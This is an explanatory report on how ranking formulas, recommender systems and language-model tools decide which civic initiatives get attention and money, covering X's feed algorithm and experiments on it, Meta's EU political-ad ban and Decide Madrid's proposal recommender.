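# When an AI system chooses which civic initiatives to amplify: whose values decide

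## What it means for a system to choose a civic initiative

A civic initiative is a proposal, petition, campaign or community project that residents or voluntary groups start and that needs attention, support or money to make progress. For example, a parent might ask for a safer crossing outside a school, or a tenants' association might ask the council for a shared garden. There are usually more initiatives than anyone can read, let alone fund, so someone has to sort them. Clerks, committees, newspaper editors and people who attended meetings used to do most of the sorting, but software now does a growing share.

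Public consultations can draw so many submissions that reading them takes months of staff time. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through its website. In Britain, a consultation with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months. Both figures come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

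A system "chooses" an initiative when its output settles which idea residents see, which one officials read, or which one gets the money. The word is shorthand, because the system has no opinion about the initiatives and calculates what people built it to calculate. "System" here covers feeds, voting formulas and language models (software that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text), from a single line of arithmetic to the largest language model.

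### How an idea grows

If a resident proposes a night bus, other people have to see the proposal before anything can come of it. On a social network, a recommender system (software that predicts what each user will respond to and orders items accordingly) determines how high the post appears. Posts lower down often go unseen. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. City platforms can work the same way. In a 2021 experiment on Decide Madrid, the Spanish capital's participation website, software suggested proposals to each user based on their interests. According to the OECD, this reduced information overload. It also meant that two neighbours could see different proposals on the same site.

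The night bus proposal then needs signatures, comments and votes. Software can alert a resident drafting a similar proposal that one already exists, which may pool support or discourage a better version. Moderation software can hide a proposal's comments as spam. *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* (Overney, 2025) lists among the risks of digital participation that the people who already speak most can account for even more of the discussion online, because they post far more often than others.

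Officials then cut the submitted proposals to a shortlist before the public votes, often working from a summary. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI analysis condensed more than 4,000 long answers about a disputed piece of land, and the results went to the city council and a citizens' assembly. *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance* (Sarabi, 2025) presents this as a gain in depth, and credits a similar exercise after the 2025 Los Angeles fires with reflecting more than the loudest voices. However, Sarabi helps to design the state programme behind the Los Angeles exercise, and offers no comparison with a human reading of the same answers. The British government did test its own tool, Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult found themes well and sped up the analysts' work, but it struggled to spot themes that were missing. If a tool missed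 the night bus, councillors might never hear of it.

A council may then allocate money directly, or residents may vote on it through participatory budgeting, where they propose projects and decide how to spend part of a public budget. Even when people cast every vote, a formula has to turn the ballots into a list of winners, and different formulas can produce different winners from the same ballots.

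If the night bus succeeds, other towns may copy it. Overney thinks AI could help spread good practice. An official who asks a chatbot what has worked elsewhere will tend to hear about projects that have been written about a lot, and according to the OECD study, language models learn mainly from English, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. A good scheme documented only in Slovene is probably at a disadvantage, though neither work measures by how much.

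Small interventions early on can have large effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan simulates a post that spreads as users reshare it. A 10% cut in the chance that a user would see the post hardly changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. To see how this can happen, suppose each person who sees a petition passes it on to 1.2 others on average, so the audience grows with every round. A 10% cut lowers that number to 1.08 and the audience still grows, but a 20% cut lowers it to 0.96 and the petition dies out.

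### Attention and money

Amplification means giving an initiative more attention than it would get in an unranked list, for example by placing it higher in a feed. Keller, in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, describes a debate that applies the term to search results, the order of posts in a newsfeed and recommended items alike. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, doubt that it belongs in legislation because its meaning is not always clear. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the unranked list to compare against. Showing the newest proposals first favors those posted just before the site gets busy in the evening, even though such a list looks unranked. A random order is a more neutral baseline, but hardly any website uses one.

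Allocation means dividing money or other scarce resources among initiatives. If a council spends its last €100,000 on a skate park, the night bus gets nothing from that budget, and its supporters will know it. Lost attention is harder to notice. If a feed ranks a group's petition low, the group sees only a low view count, which seems normal because most posts reach few people. Unlike a group that loses a grant, it may never learn that there was a decision to complain about.

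The two are connected, of course. Votes often decide the money, and people vote for what they have come across.

### Fixed formulas and trained models

Some systems apply rules that a person wrote down in full, such as funding projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Anyone with the vote totals can check the result. Other systems learn their rules from examples. Engineers give a program thousands of past proposals and their outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes. The resulting model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, and nobody may be able to explain why it scored one proposal above another.

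Facebook has used both. In 2010 it ordered feeds with EdgeRank, a formula that combined a user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age. Engineers set the values by hand, and photos, for instance, counted for more than text. By 2018 a trained model was predicting how likely each user was to like, comment on or reshare each item, and the system then worked out something close to this:

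*score = closeness × (weight of a like × chance of a like + weight of a comment × chance of a comment + …)*

The model learned from data how likely people are to like or comment on each initiative, but staff chose how much each response counts, and those weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose the model gives the night bus a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and the skate park 5% and 3%. If a comment counts the same as a like, the bus leads by 0.11 to 0.08. If a comment counts as five likes, the skate park leads by 0.20 to 0.15, even though the predictions are the same. Human judgement therefore still shapes a trained system, but in fewer and less visible places.

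### Four initiatives, four winners

Suppose a town can fund only one of four proposals, or put only one at the top of its website. It has four measurements of each.

| Initiative | Clicks | Votes | Support in its least favourable district | People in acute need whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skate park | 9,000 | 400 | 20% | 10 |
| Night bus | 3,000 | 700 | 35% | 60 |
| Tree planting | 2,000 | 500 | 60% | 0 |
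| Clinic interpreters | 1,000 | 150 | 25% | 300 |

A system that ranks a town's proposed projects by clicks puts the skate park first, while one that ranks them by votes puts the night bus first. A town that wants a project no district dislikes would plant trees, which have 60% support even in the district where they are least popular. A town that gives priority to acute need would hire the interpreters, who came last in both clicks and votes but would help five times as many people in acute need as the bus. None of these rankings contains an arithmetical mistake, and the software that produced them could be flawless.

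The council might try to avoid choosing one measure by combining all four. If it simply adds the numbers, the skate park wins, because clicks come in thousands and people in need come in dozens. It would look fairer to divide each figure by the highest in its column, so that every measure runs from 0 to 1, and then add the four. The night bus then wins with 2.12 points, against 1.94 each for the skate park and the trees and 1.74 for the interpreters. But equal weights are also a choice. Counting clicks twice puts the skate park first, counting the least favourable district twice puts the trees first, and counting need twice puts the interpreters first. Combining the measures replaces the choice of a column with a choice of weights, which fewer residents will think to check.

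### Where values enter

The column that the town picks is its objective, the quantity that builders set a system to maximise. Choosing it is a judgement about what public support is for. Sometimes that judgement means rejecting the objective built into a tool. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* reports that WeVis, a Thai group that runs a platform for public input on constitutional reform, decided against AI summaries because it believes they favour the majority and make minority views disappear. WeVis instead uses AI to help people find their way through everything participants said.

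Most objectives rely on a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people care about. Clicks are a poor proxy for public interest in the invented town, where the skate park got about four votes per hundred clicks and tree planting got 25. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails were common until the company switched to watch time. The stated goal of Facebook's 2018 formula was to show people more from friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach. Even "people in acute need" is a proxy. Tree planting scores zero in the table because somebody defined acute need in a way that leaves out, for example, elderly residents in overheated flats.

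Data also bring in values, though less visibly, because they record some people's behaviour more than others'. Overney points to research in which a privileged minority does most of the participating. Patients who need an interpreter at the clinic are also unlikely to click through a website in a language they read poorly, so the 150 votes for interpreters may reflect who can use the website as much as how many people support the idea. A model that learns from such votes what a "popular" proposal looks like will reproduce this gap in participation.

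Exclusions determine which options are never ranked. Large platforms first cut everything they could show a user to a few hundred items and rank only those. Towns have eligibility rules, which can matter more than the objective. If the council rules out the interpreters because a regional authority runs the clinics, the night bus ranks first on need, with 60 people, and it will look as though need decided the result.

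Finally, someone may have the power to override the result. Facebook's engineers in effect did so in advance when they multiplied scores by closeness, which pushed friends' posts up even if that meant fewer clicks and comments. In a town hall the power may belong to a mayor, a committee or nobody. Whoever holds it can correct for a badly chosen proxy, but can just as easily save a councillor's pet project. The power may also go unused, because people can fall into what the OECD study calls "automation bias", the habit of accepting a computer's output without scrutiny. The study warns that this habit grows when people take the output to be impartial. As a remedy, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a short version of the joint study, proposes that governments publish where they use algorithms, how these affect the process and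 how citizens can object. Its model is the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

### Neutrality, capture and legitimacy

People who defend a selection often call it neutral, and they can mean any of three things. Neutrality of procedure means the same rule applies to every initiative, such as counting each vote once. Neutrality of aim means nobody designed the rule to favour anyone. Neutrality of effect means no kind of project and no group of residents systematically wins or loses. A vote count can be neutral in procedure and aim and still leave the same district without a project year after year.

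Capture occurs when an organised interest that the process was not meant to favour controls the selection. If a chain of skate shops got its customers in other cities to click on the skate park until it topped the list, that would be capture, even if every click came from a real person. A residents' group that knocks on doors to win its neighbours' votes is using the process as intended.

A decision is legitimate when the people who lose by it have reason to accept it, even if they disagree with the outcome. Backers of the night bus may still think the town chose wrongly but accept the trees because, for example, they knew the rule beforehand or had a real chance to contest it.

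### How widely governments use AI in participation

There is no census of AI use in civic participation, but an OECD and Bertelsmann Stiftung study gives the best recent picture. Its researchers gathered 50 cases from 22 countries by desk research, and they caution that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. They sorted the cases into nine types. The largest, with 15 cases, is "sense-making", software that groups and summarises what residents wrote. Chatbots and other virtual assistants have nine cases, translation has eight, and no other type has more than four. Most cases are local, and 32 of the 50 are pilots or one-off projects. Participation is still one of the more common areas for government AI. In an earlier OECD collection of 200 government uses, 29 concerned participation and open government, second only to public services with 45. None of the nine types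 is specifically about selecting initiatives. Sense-making comes closest, since it affects which ideas officials notice. Because the study focuses on government-run processes, it leaves out most commercial feeds and private grant formulas.

The cases below include such feeds and formulas as well as city platforms, and cover the stages of an initiative from being seen to being judged.

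## X's feed algorithm and Meta's advertising ban in the EU

A campaign on a social network can reach strangers through posts that the feed ranks highly or through paid ads. Researchers have studied the feed on X, formerly Twitter, more closely than most, and several experiments show how its ranking affects politics. Buying ads has become harder in the European Union, where Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped accepting ads about politics and social issues in October 2025.

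### How X ranks a post

X (2026) published a description of its "For You" feed alongside the ranking code, and updated it on 15 May. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, some from those accounts and the rest from a search across the whole platform. In that search, a model converts the user's history and every post into strings of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A residents' group with very few followers depends on this search to reach strangers, so its petition has to resemble things those strangers already respond to.

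Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Next, a transformer (the type of neural network used in chatbots) predicts how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways. Eleven of them, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or lingering on the post, suggest interest. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, as Facebook's 2018 formula did, but with negative weights for reactions such as blocking or reporting.

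Suppose a like has an invented weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A polite post about the night bus has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15. A furious post accusing the council of killing the town centre has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.4% chance of a block, so it scores 0.04 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.24. The furious post ranks higher even though readers are less likely to like it and four times as likely to block its author.

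The software then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. A final check removes spam and violent material. The transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates, so its scores don't reflect whether a feed already has ten posts about national politics and none about the user's own town.

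### What X has disclosed

Twitter first published part of its ranking code in 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called it a highly redacted and incomplete part of the system but saw no sign that the code was fake. The release included weights, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that predicted negative feedback weighed heavily, so users could improve their feeds by telling the software what they did not want. Twitter had already changed the weights file once by the time that essay appeared. The essay also warned that people could use published weights to game the ranking.

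X released a rebuilt system in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The company writes that it has removed every hand-made rule about content and most shortcuts, and that the transformer now learns what is relevant from users' behaviour. The May update includes a small trained model that outsiders can run themselves. But the description gives the scoring formula without the weights, which can change the ranking. In the example above, cutting the weight of a reply from 10 to 5 would put the night bus back on top, by 0.10 to 0.04.

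*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that X's earlier code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, and that any such preference would now be inside the trained model, where reading the code will not reveal it. The institute also argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts learns to favour populist and right-wing accounts, because insults and outrage draw more reactions. This is a plausible explanation of how a tilt could arise, but the published code cannot confirm it. Testing it requires comparing what people see with and without the ranking.

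X's staff also keep changing the system. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Musk and the head of product, Nikita Bier, said the algorithm needed rethinking. They were responding to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had written that X felt more aggressive than ever and that the algorithm encouraged this. In July X began showing users more posts from people with whom they share a mutual follow. Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026) quotes Bier as explaining that "this data was missing from the algo", which had made the replies feel like a battleground full of strangers. A street association whose members all follow one another probably gained from this change, though it had no say in it and no easy way to measure the gain. In October Musk outlined models that would better predict how long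 people look at a post and whether they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X has not explained the rollout, or how much reading time will count relative to likes and reposts.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

The best evidence on how X's ranking affects people comes from an experiment in the summer of 2023, when X still ran an older version of the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They worked without the company's help, which was possible because X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" tab and a "Following" tab that showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers could pay some people to stay on one tab and some to stay on the other, then compare the groups. The polling firm YouGov recruited active users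 in the United States, and 4,965 of them completed both the initial survey and the final one, on average seven weeks later. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people to a feed regardless of which they had used before. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, and of switching it off among 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

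| Outcome after about seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
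| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed political activists | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant at the 5% level except the effect on following activists, which narrowly misses it (P = 0.061). None of the effects of switching it off is distinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards the other side. Republicans and independents appear to account for the shift in opinion, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

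The effects are modest. For example, 42.5% of the algorithmic group's priorities were Republican ones, against 37.8% in the group that stayed chronological. The figure for conservative accounts comes from only 556 people who shared their X usernames, so the gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. However, it is supported by a further check, in which the researchers worked out what participants would see if everyone used the chronological feed. People who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched.

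The researchers also use that check to explain why switching off had no effect. The algorithm introduces users to activists, some users follow them, and the activists' posts keep arriving after the algorithm is switched off. Another possible explanation is that the two groups of users differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, whiter and better educated, and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits, and the difference between the effects of switching on and off remained. They concede that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it. In that case, the effect of switching on might apply only to the minority of users who had chosen to avoid the algorithm.

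The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds, to see what the algorithm promotes. A language model sorted the posts by political leaning and type of account, and human annotators checked the results.

| What the feeds contained | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
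| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimate that a post in the algorithmic feed was about 20% more likely to be conservative and 3% more likely to be liberal. The algorithm promoted activists on both sides. It cut posts from news outlets by more than half, a much larger change than the political tilt.

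### Earlier and later studies

Experiments on Meta's platforms had found no such effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, users engaged less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no such effect on X either. That difference would explain the two results, but this is a conjecture until someone tests switching the algorithm on for Facebook users. Alternatively, the platforms may differ, since their owners have different aims and X attracts people who want politics.

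The algorithm's tilt to the right predates Musk's ownership. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared the reach of politicians' posts with and without the algorithm, and found that it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' algorithmic and chronological feeds shortly before Twitter became X, and found that the algorithm also concentrated attention on fewer accounts, above all Musk's.

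Other evidence is more favorable to the algorithm. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an audit in which users kept to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline for a week. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, as in Gauthier and colleagues' data, but that news was less extreme, less likely to match the user's own politics and slightly more reliable. Ranking by engagement therefore does not push every kind of content towards the extremes.

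### What users do and what they say they want

An engagement formula treats a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user answered questions about a mix of the top ten tweets from their algorithmic timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices were 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary) more partisan than the recent ones, 0.24 more hostile to the other political side and 0.47 angrier.

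Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological ones for political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm therefore seems to serve people tolerably well on sport or jokes but badly on politics, which includes many civic campaigns.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets that users said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want could produce a calmer feed that also tells them less about what their opponents think. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement formula had picked, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil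 ones from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that fitted them. Bernstein attributes this to platforms treating people's engagement as a sign that they want more, whether they engage because they agree or because they are angry.

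One response is to let users set the objective. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that lets people assign weights to values and reorders their feeds to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the new feeds reflected the chosen values and differed a lot from the engagement-ranked ones. Epstein warns that such feeds could end up echoing users' personal tastes. Choosing civic initiatives adds another difficulty, because a user who gives a high weight to tradition or achievement has not indicated whether the town needs a night bus.

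Someone other than the user can also choose the objective. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that reordered the X feed before the user saw it, again without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

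The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, and 1,256 people finished it. After three days of observation, the extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them. After the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Users did not engage significantly less when they saw fewer hostile posts, which weakens the argument that platforms have to choose between civility and income.

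In the experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. On this evidence, an engagement formula would spread hostility mainly because it spreads politics. Milli and colleagues, however, found that the posts the algorithm chose were more hostile than those in the chronological timeline. The two studies covered different people in different years, and X had changed its system in between, so both could be right. The experiment also lasted only a week and measured feelings the day after it ended. Although the researchers took the eight signs from earlier research, counting opposition to bipartisanship as a fault is a political judgement. A campaign telling voters never to trust the party that closed the library could lose reach under such a rule. X uses a different principle for Community Notes, the corrections users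 write under misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful.

### What follows for grassroots causes

None of these researchers tracked petitions, neighbourhood projects or any other civic initiative. A shift in views on Ukraine is not evidence that a campaign for a school crossing gets more or fewer signatures. A tilt towards conservative posts does not necessarily mean that left-leaning residents' groups lose out, because most local causes have no clear party affiliation and the studies come almost entirely from the United States. X has since replaced the system that Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues tested, so the sizes of the effects may have changed.

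In Gauthier and colleagues' data, half the posts in the chronological feed had 40 likes or fewer, and a quarter had four or fewer. In the algorithmic feed, only a quarter had 174 or fewer. Part of this gap arises because posts that the algorithm shows to many people collect more likes. Even so, a neighbourhood petition with a dozen likes would look ordinary in the chronological feed and would be rare in the algorithmic one. A local cause seems unlikely to collect hundreds of likes from a district of a few thousand people, most of whom are not on X.

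The algorithm shows far fewer posts from news outlets, which probably also hurts campaigns, since many grow when a local paper writes about them. Activist accounts did better, which gives organisers a reason to sound like them. An organiser who knows that replies count for a lot may turn a request for a bus into an attack on the mayor. The campaign may then reach more people but lose residents who would have supported a bus.

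A chronological feed would not solve the problem, since it shows only accounts the user already follows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that with such a feed users would retweet about 1.5 fewer times each on average, but would spread their retweets more evenly across the accounts they follow. That would help a tenants' association with 200 followers but not one founded last week. However, the model could not have shown a newcomer gaining, because its users could see only accounts they had retweeted before.

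A platform's announcements are a poor guide to what a change will do. Facebook made several updates that moved its feed towards personal posts and away from publishers and civic posts, and the one in 2021 explicitly reduced political and civic news. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares what users saw afterwards with a forecast of what they would have seen without the updates. The total volume of political posts changed by less than 1%, and the effect was not statistically significant until the third year. The study does not separate out civic groups' posts, so groups that blamed the updates for their falling reach may have been right, but political content as a whole did not disappear.

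On X, the company sets the criterion and users supply the data it is applied to. Organised groups can influence the result by getting supporters to reply and repost at the right moment. Users who dislike the outcome can mark posts as unwanted or switch to the other tab, but these options are for readers and don't help someone whose petition nobody saw.

### Meta's advertising ban

Advertising used to let groups bypass the feed ranking. A tenants' group could pay Facebook €50 to show its petition to people in its town, whether or not they followed the group or usually responded to petitions.

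The law behind Meta's decision is Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, most of which took effect on 10 October 2025. It allows political ads but requires each one to carry a label and a notice that states who paid, how much, and which election or legislative process it concerns. Platforms may use personal data to target political ads only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person separately agreed to its use for political advertising. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover.

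The regulation treats an ad from a political actor, such as a party or a candidate, as political unless it is purely private or commercial. An ad from anyone else is political if it is liable and designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and rules, at local as well as national level. A paid appeal for a new council bylaw on traffic could therefore count as political, while one for volunteers to paint a playground should not.

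Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop accepting political, electoral and social issue ads across the EU from early October, calling the EU's requirements for such ads unworkable. It said the consent rule would have forced it to offer an advertising product that worked for neither advertisers nor users, with no assurance that regulators would accept it as legal. Meta stressed that people and organisations could still post about politics without paying. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would also stop political advertising in the EU.

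Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some merit, because a platform has to judge whether each of millions of ads is "designed to influence" a law. But Meta's own category is much broader than the regulation's, because it depends largely on an ad's subject rather than on what the ad sets out to influence. Its "social issues" in the EU include health, immigration, crime, the economy, environmental politics, and civil and social rights, and an ad can qualify by arguing for or against something within them. Much of what charities do therefore falls within the category, including work that has no connection with an election or a bill.

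Advertisers are supposed to declare whether an ad belongs to the category. Meta also checks ads itself, largely with software that looks at the text, images and linked page, and advertisers can ask for another review after a rejection. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) tested the accuracy of such checks before the ban, using 33.8 million ads from around the 2020 US election. Among ads that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook missed 61% more political ads worldwide than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the ads it flagged were not political. Meta has had years to improve its software since then, so present error rates may be lower.

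Some wrong rejections are unavoidable when few ads are forbidden. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 ads are about social issues, and that the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would reject 180 ads correctly and 98 by mistake, so more than a third of its rejections would be wrong. These mistakes would fall more often on ads for a cancer screening day or a refugee language café, which use the same words as political ads, than on ads for trainers.

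The ban also made labelling mistakes more serious. Before, a charity whose ad Facebook had wrongly labelled political could still run it after verifying its identity and adding a line saying who paid. Now the charity can only appeal or rewrite the ad until it passes the automated check, which may mean removing the sentence that explains the problem the charity works on.

Charities and campaign groups objected that they had lost a cheap way to find supporters, donors and people in need of help because of a law aimed mainly at hidden influence on elections. They also said the ban favours businesses. An energy company can keep advertising its tariffs and green image as long as it avoids the debate over climate policy, but a group that wants to criticise the company's emissions has to enter that debate, so it cannot advertise. Meta can correctly answer that it applies the same rule to everyone,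 but that makes only the procedure neutral. The rule still restricts organisations that promote an argument more than those that sell a product.

The strongest case for the ban comes from Hungary. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, was in government when the ban began, and it and its allied groups had been among the heaviest spenders on political Facebook ads in the EU. Critics of the government welcomed the ban because it removed an advantage the opposition could not afford to match, a few months before the parliamentary election of April 2026. They had reason to think unpaid reach would be fairer to their side, since the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, drew very large audiences on Facebook with ordinary posts.

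That argument works for a challenger who is already famous. The party that spent millions on ads lost far more advertising by value than a tenants' group that spent €50, but the party kept its other media and its existing followers. The tenants' group has to rely on the feed, where its petition competes for replies with posts by Orbán and Magyar.

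## Decide Madrid: how the order of a list affects support

Decide Madrid is a city-run website for residents' ideas, with no advertisers and no owner who profits from attention. Madrid launched it in September 2015, a few months after Ahora Madrid, a left-wing alliance that had campaigned for more direct democracy, took over the city government. The site runs on CONSUL, free software that the council developed and that institutions in 35 countries have used. In their paper *Decide Madrid*, Pina, Torres and colleagues call the site an international reference point. It won a United Nations public service award in 2018, but hardly any of the ideas residents posted there reached a vote.

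### How a proposal gets to a vote

Anyone who registers can post a proposal with a title and a description. Residents aged 16 or over who have verified their identity can then support it. If 1% of that age group do so within twelve months, which in 2022 meant 28,564 people, the site opens 45 days of discussion, and residents then have a week to vote for or against. If a majority votes in favour, the council has to study the proposal and publish its reasons if it refuses, but it does not have to act, because the Spanish constitution does not allow binding referendums. Residents also decide how to spend €50 million to €100 million a year through a separate participatory budget.

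In 2021 the council asked The GovLab, an American research group, to evaluate the site. Noveck, Gambrell and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding and Strengthening Engagement on Decide Madrid*, counted more than 28,000 proposals since the launch. Two had reached the 1%, both from the first year. One was a 14-point sustainability plan, which led the city to set up a climate monitoring commission. The other asked for a single ticket for all public transport, and the city government rejected it.

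Noveck and colleagues give several reasons for this. They think the support threshold is too high and that people gave up once they saw that their support led to nothing. Residents pressed the support button 1.1 million times in 2015 but only 32,226 times in 2020, barely enough for one proposal to reach the threshold if everyone had backed the same one. The council does not comment on proposals, so residents keep posting ideas that the city has no power to carry out, such as a new airport in a neighbouring municipality. Support also splits between near-identical proposals. Residents had a lot to read too, with about 6,190 proposals posted a year from 2016 to 2018, or 17 a day.

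The signature threshold probably matters less than it seems. The GovLab's *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022) compares Madrid with Finland, where parliament must consider any citizens' initiative that collects 50,000 signatures. That is a little under 1% of Finns, and 56 of more than 1,000 initiatives have reached it. A national campaign can count on newspapers and established organisations, but a Madrid resident who wants more benches cannot. Finnish organisers also know that parliament has to respond.

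### Software that suggests proposals

*Personalized recommendations in e-participation* (Cantador, Bellogín and colleagues, 2017) examines whether software could pick out the few proposals that would interest each resident. The researchers, from two Madrid universities, collected the 16,880 proposals posted on Decide Madrid up to May of that year. The site shows how many people voted for a proposal but not who they were, so the researchers treated a comment as a sign of interest.

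The researchers compared several ways of choosing which proposals to show. One finds residents who commented on the same proposals as the user and suggests whatever else those residents commented on. Another uses only content, so a user who has commented on proposals tagged "transport" or with the name of a district gets more proposals with those tags. A hybrid finds residents whose comments fall under similar tags to the user's, even if they never commented on the same proposal, and suggests proposals those residents commented on. The simplest method shows everyone the proposals with the most comments.

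To test the methods, the team hid a fifth of the comments, used the rest to generate 50 suggestions per user with each method, and measured precision, the share of suggestions that matched a hidden comment.

| Method | Precision | Users it could serve | Proposals it ever suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 0.8% | 39% | 24% |
| Content, all tags | 0.2% | 58% | 24% |
| Content, place tags only | 0.1% | 58% | 9% |
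| Hybrid | 0.3% | 58% | 27% |
| Most commented | 0.1% | 100% | 0.4% |

Even a perfect list of 50 would have scored only about 2% on precision, because commenters had left only about five comments each, with roughly one hidden comment per person to find. The similar-users method came closest but could not make suggestions for most users, because it needs some user history. The most-commented list could serve everyone, including newcomers, but it drew on only a few dozen of the nearly 17,000 proposals. The hybrid spread its suggestions most widely, and Cantador and colleagues considered it a good compromise.

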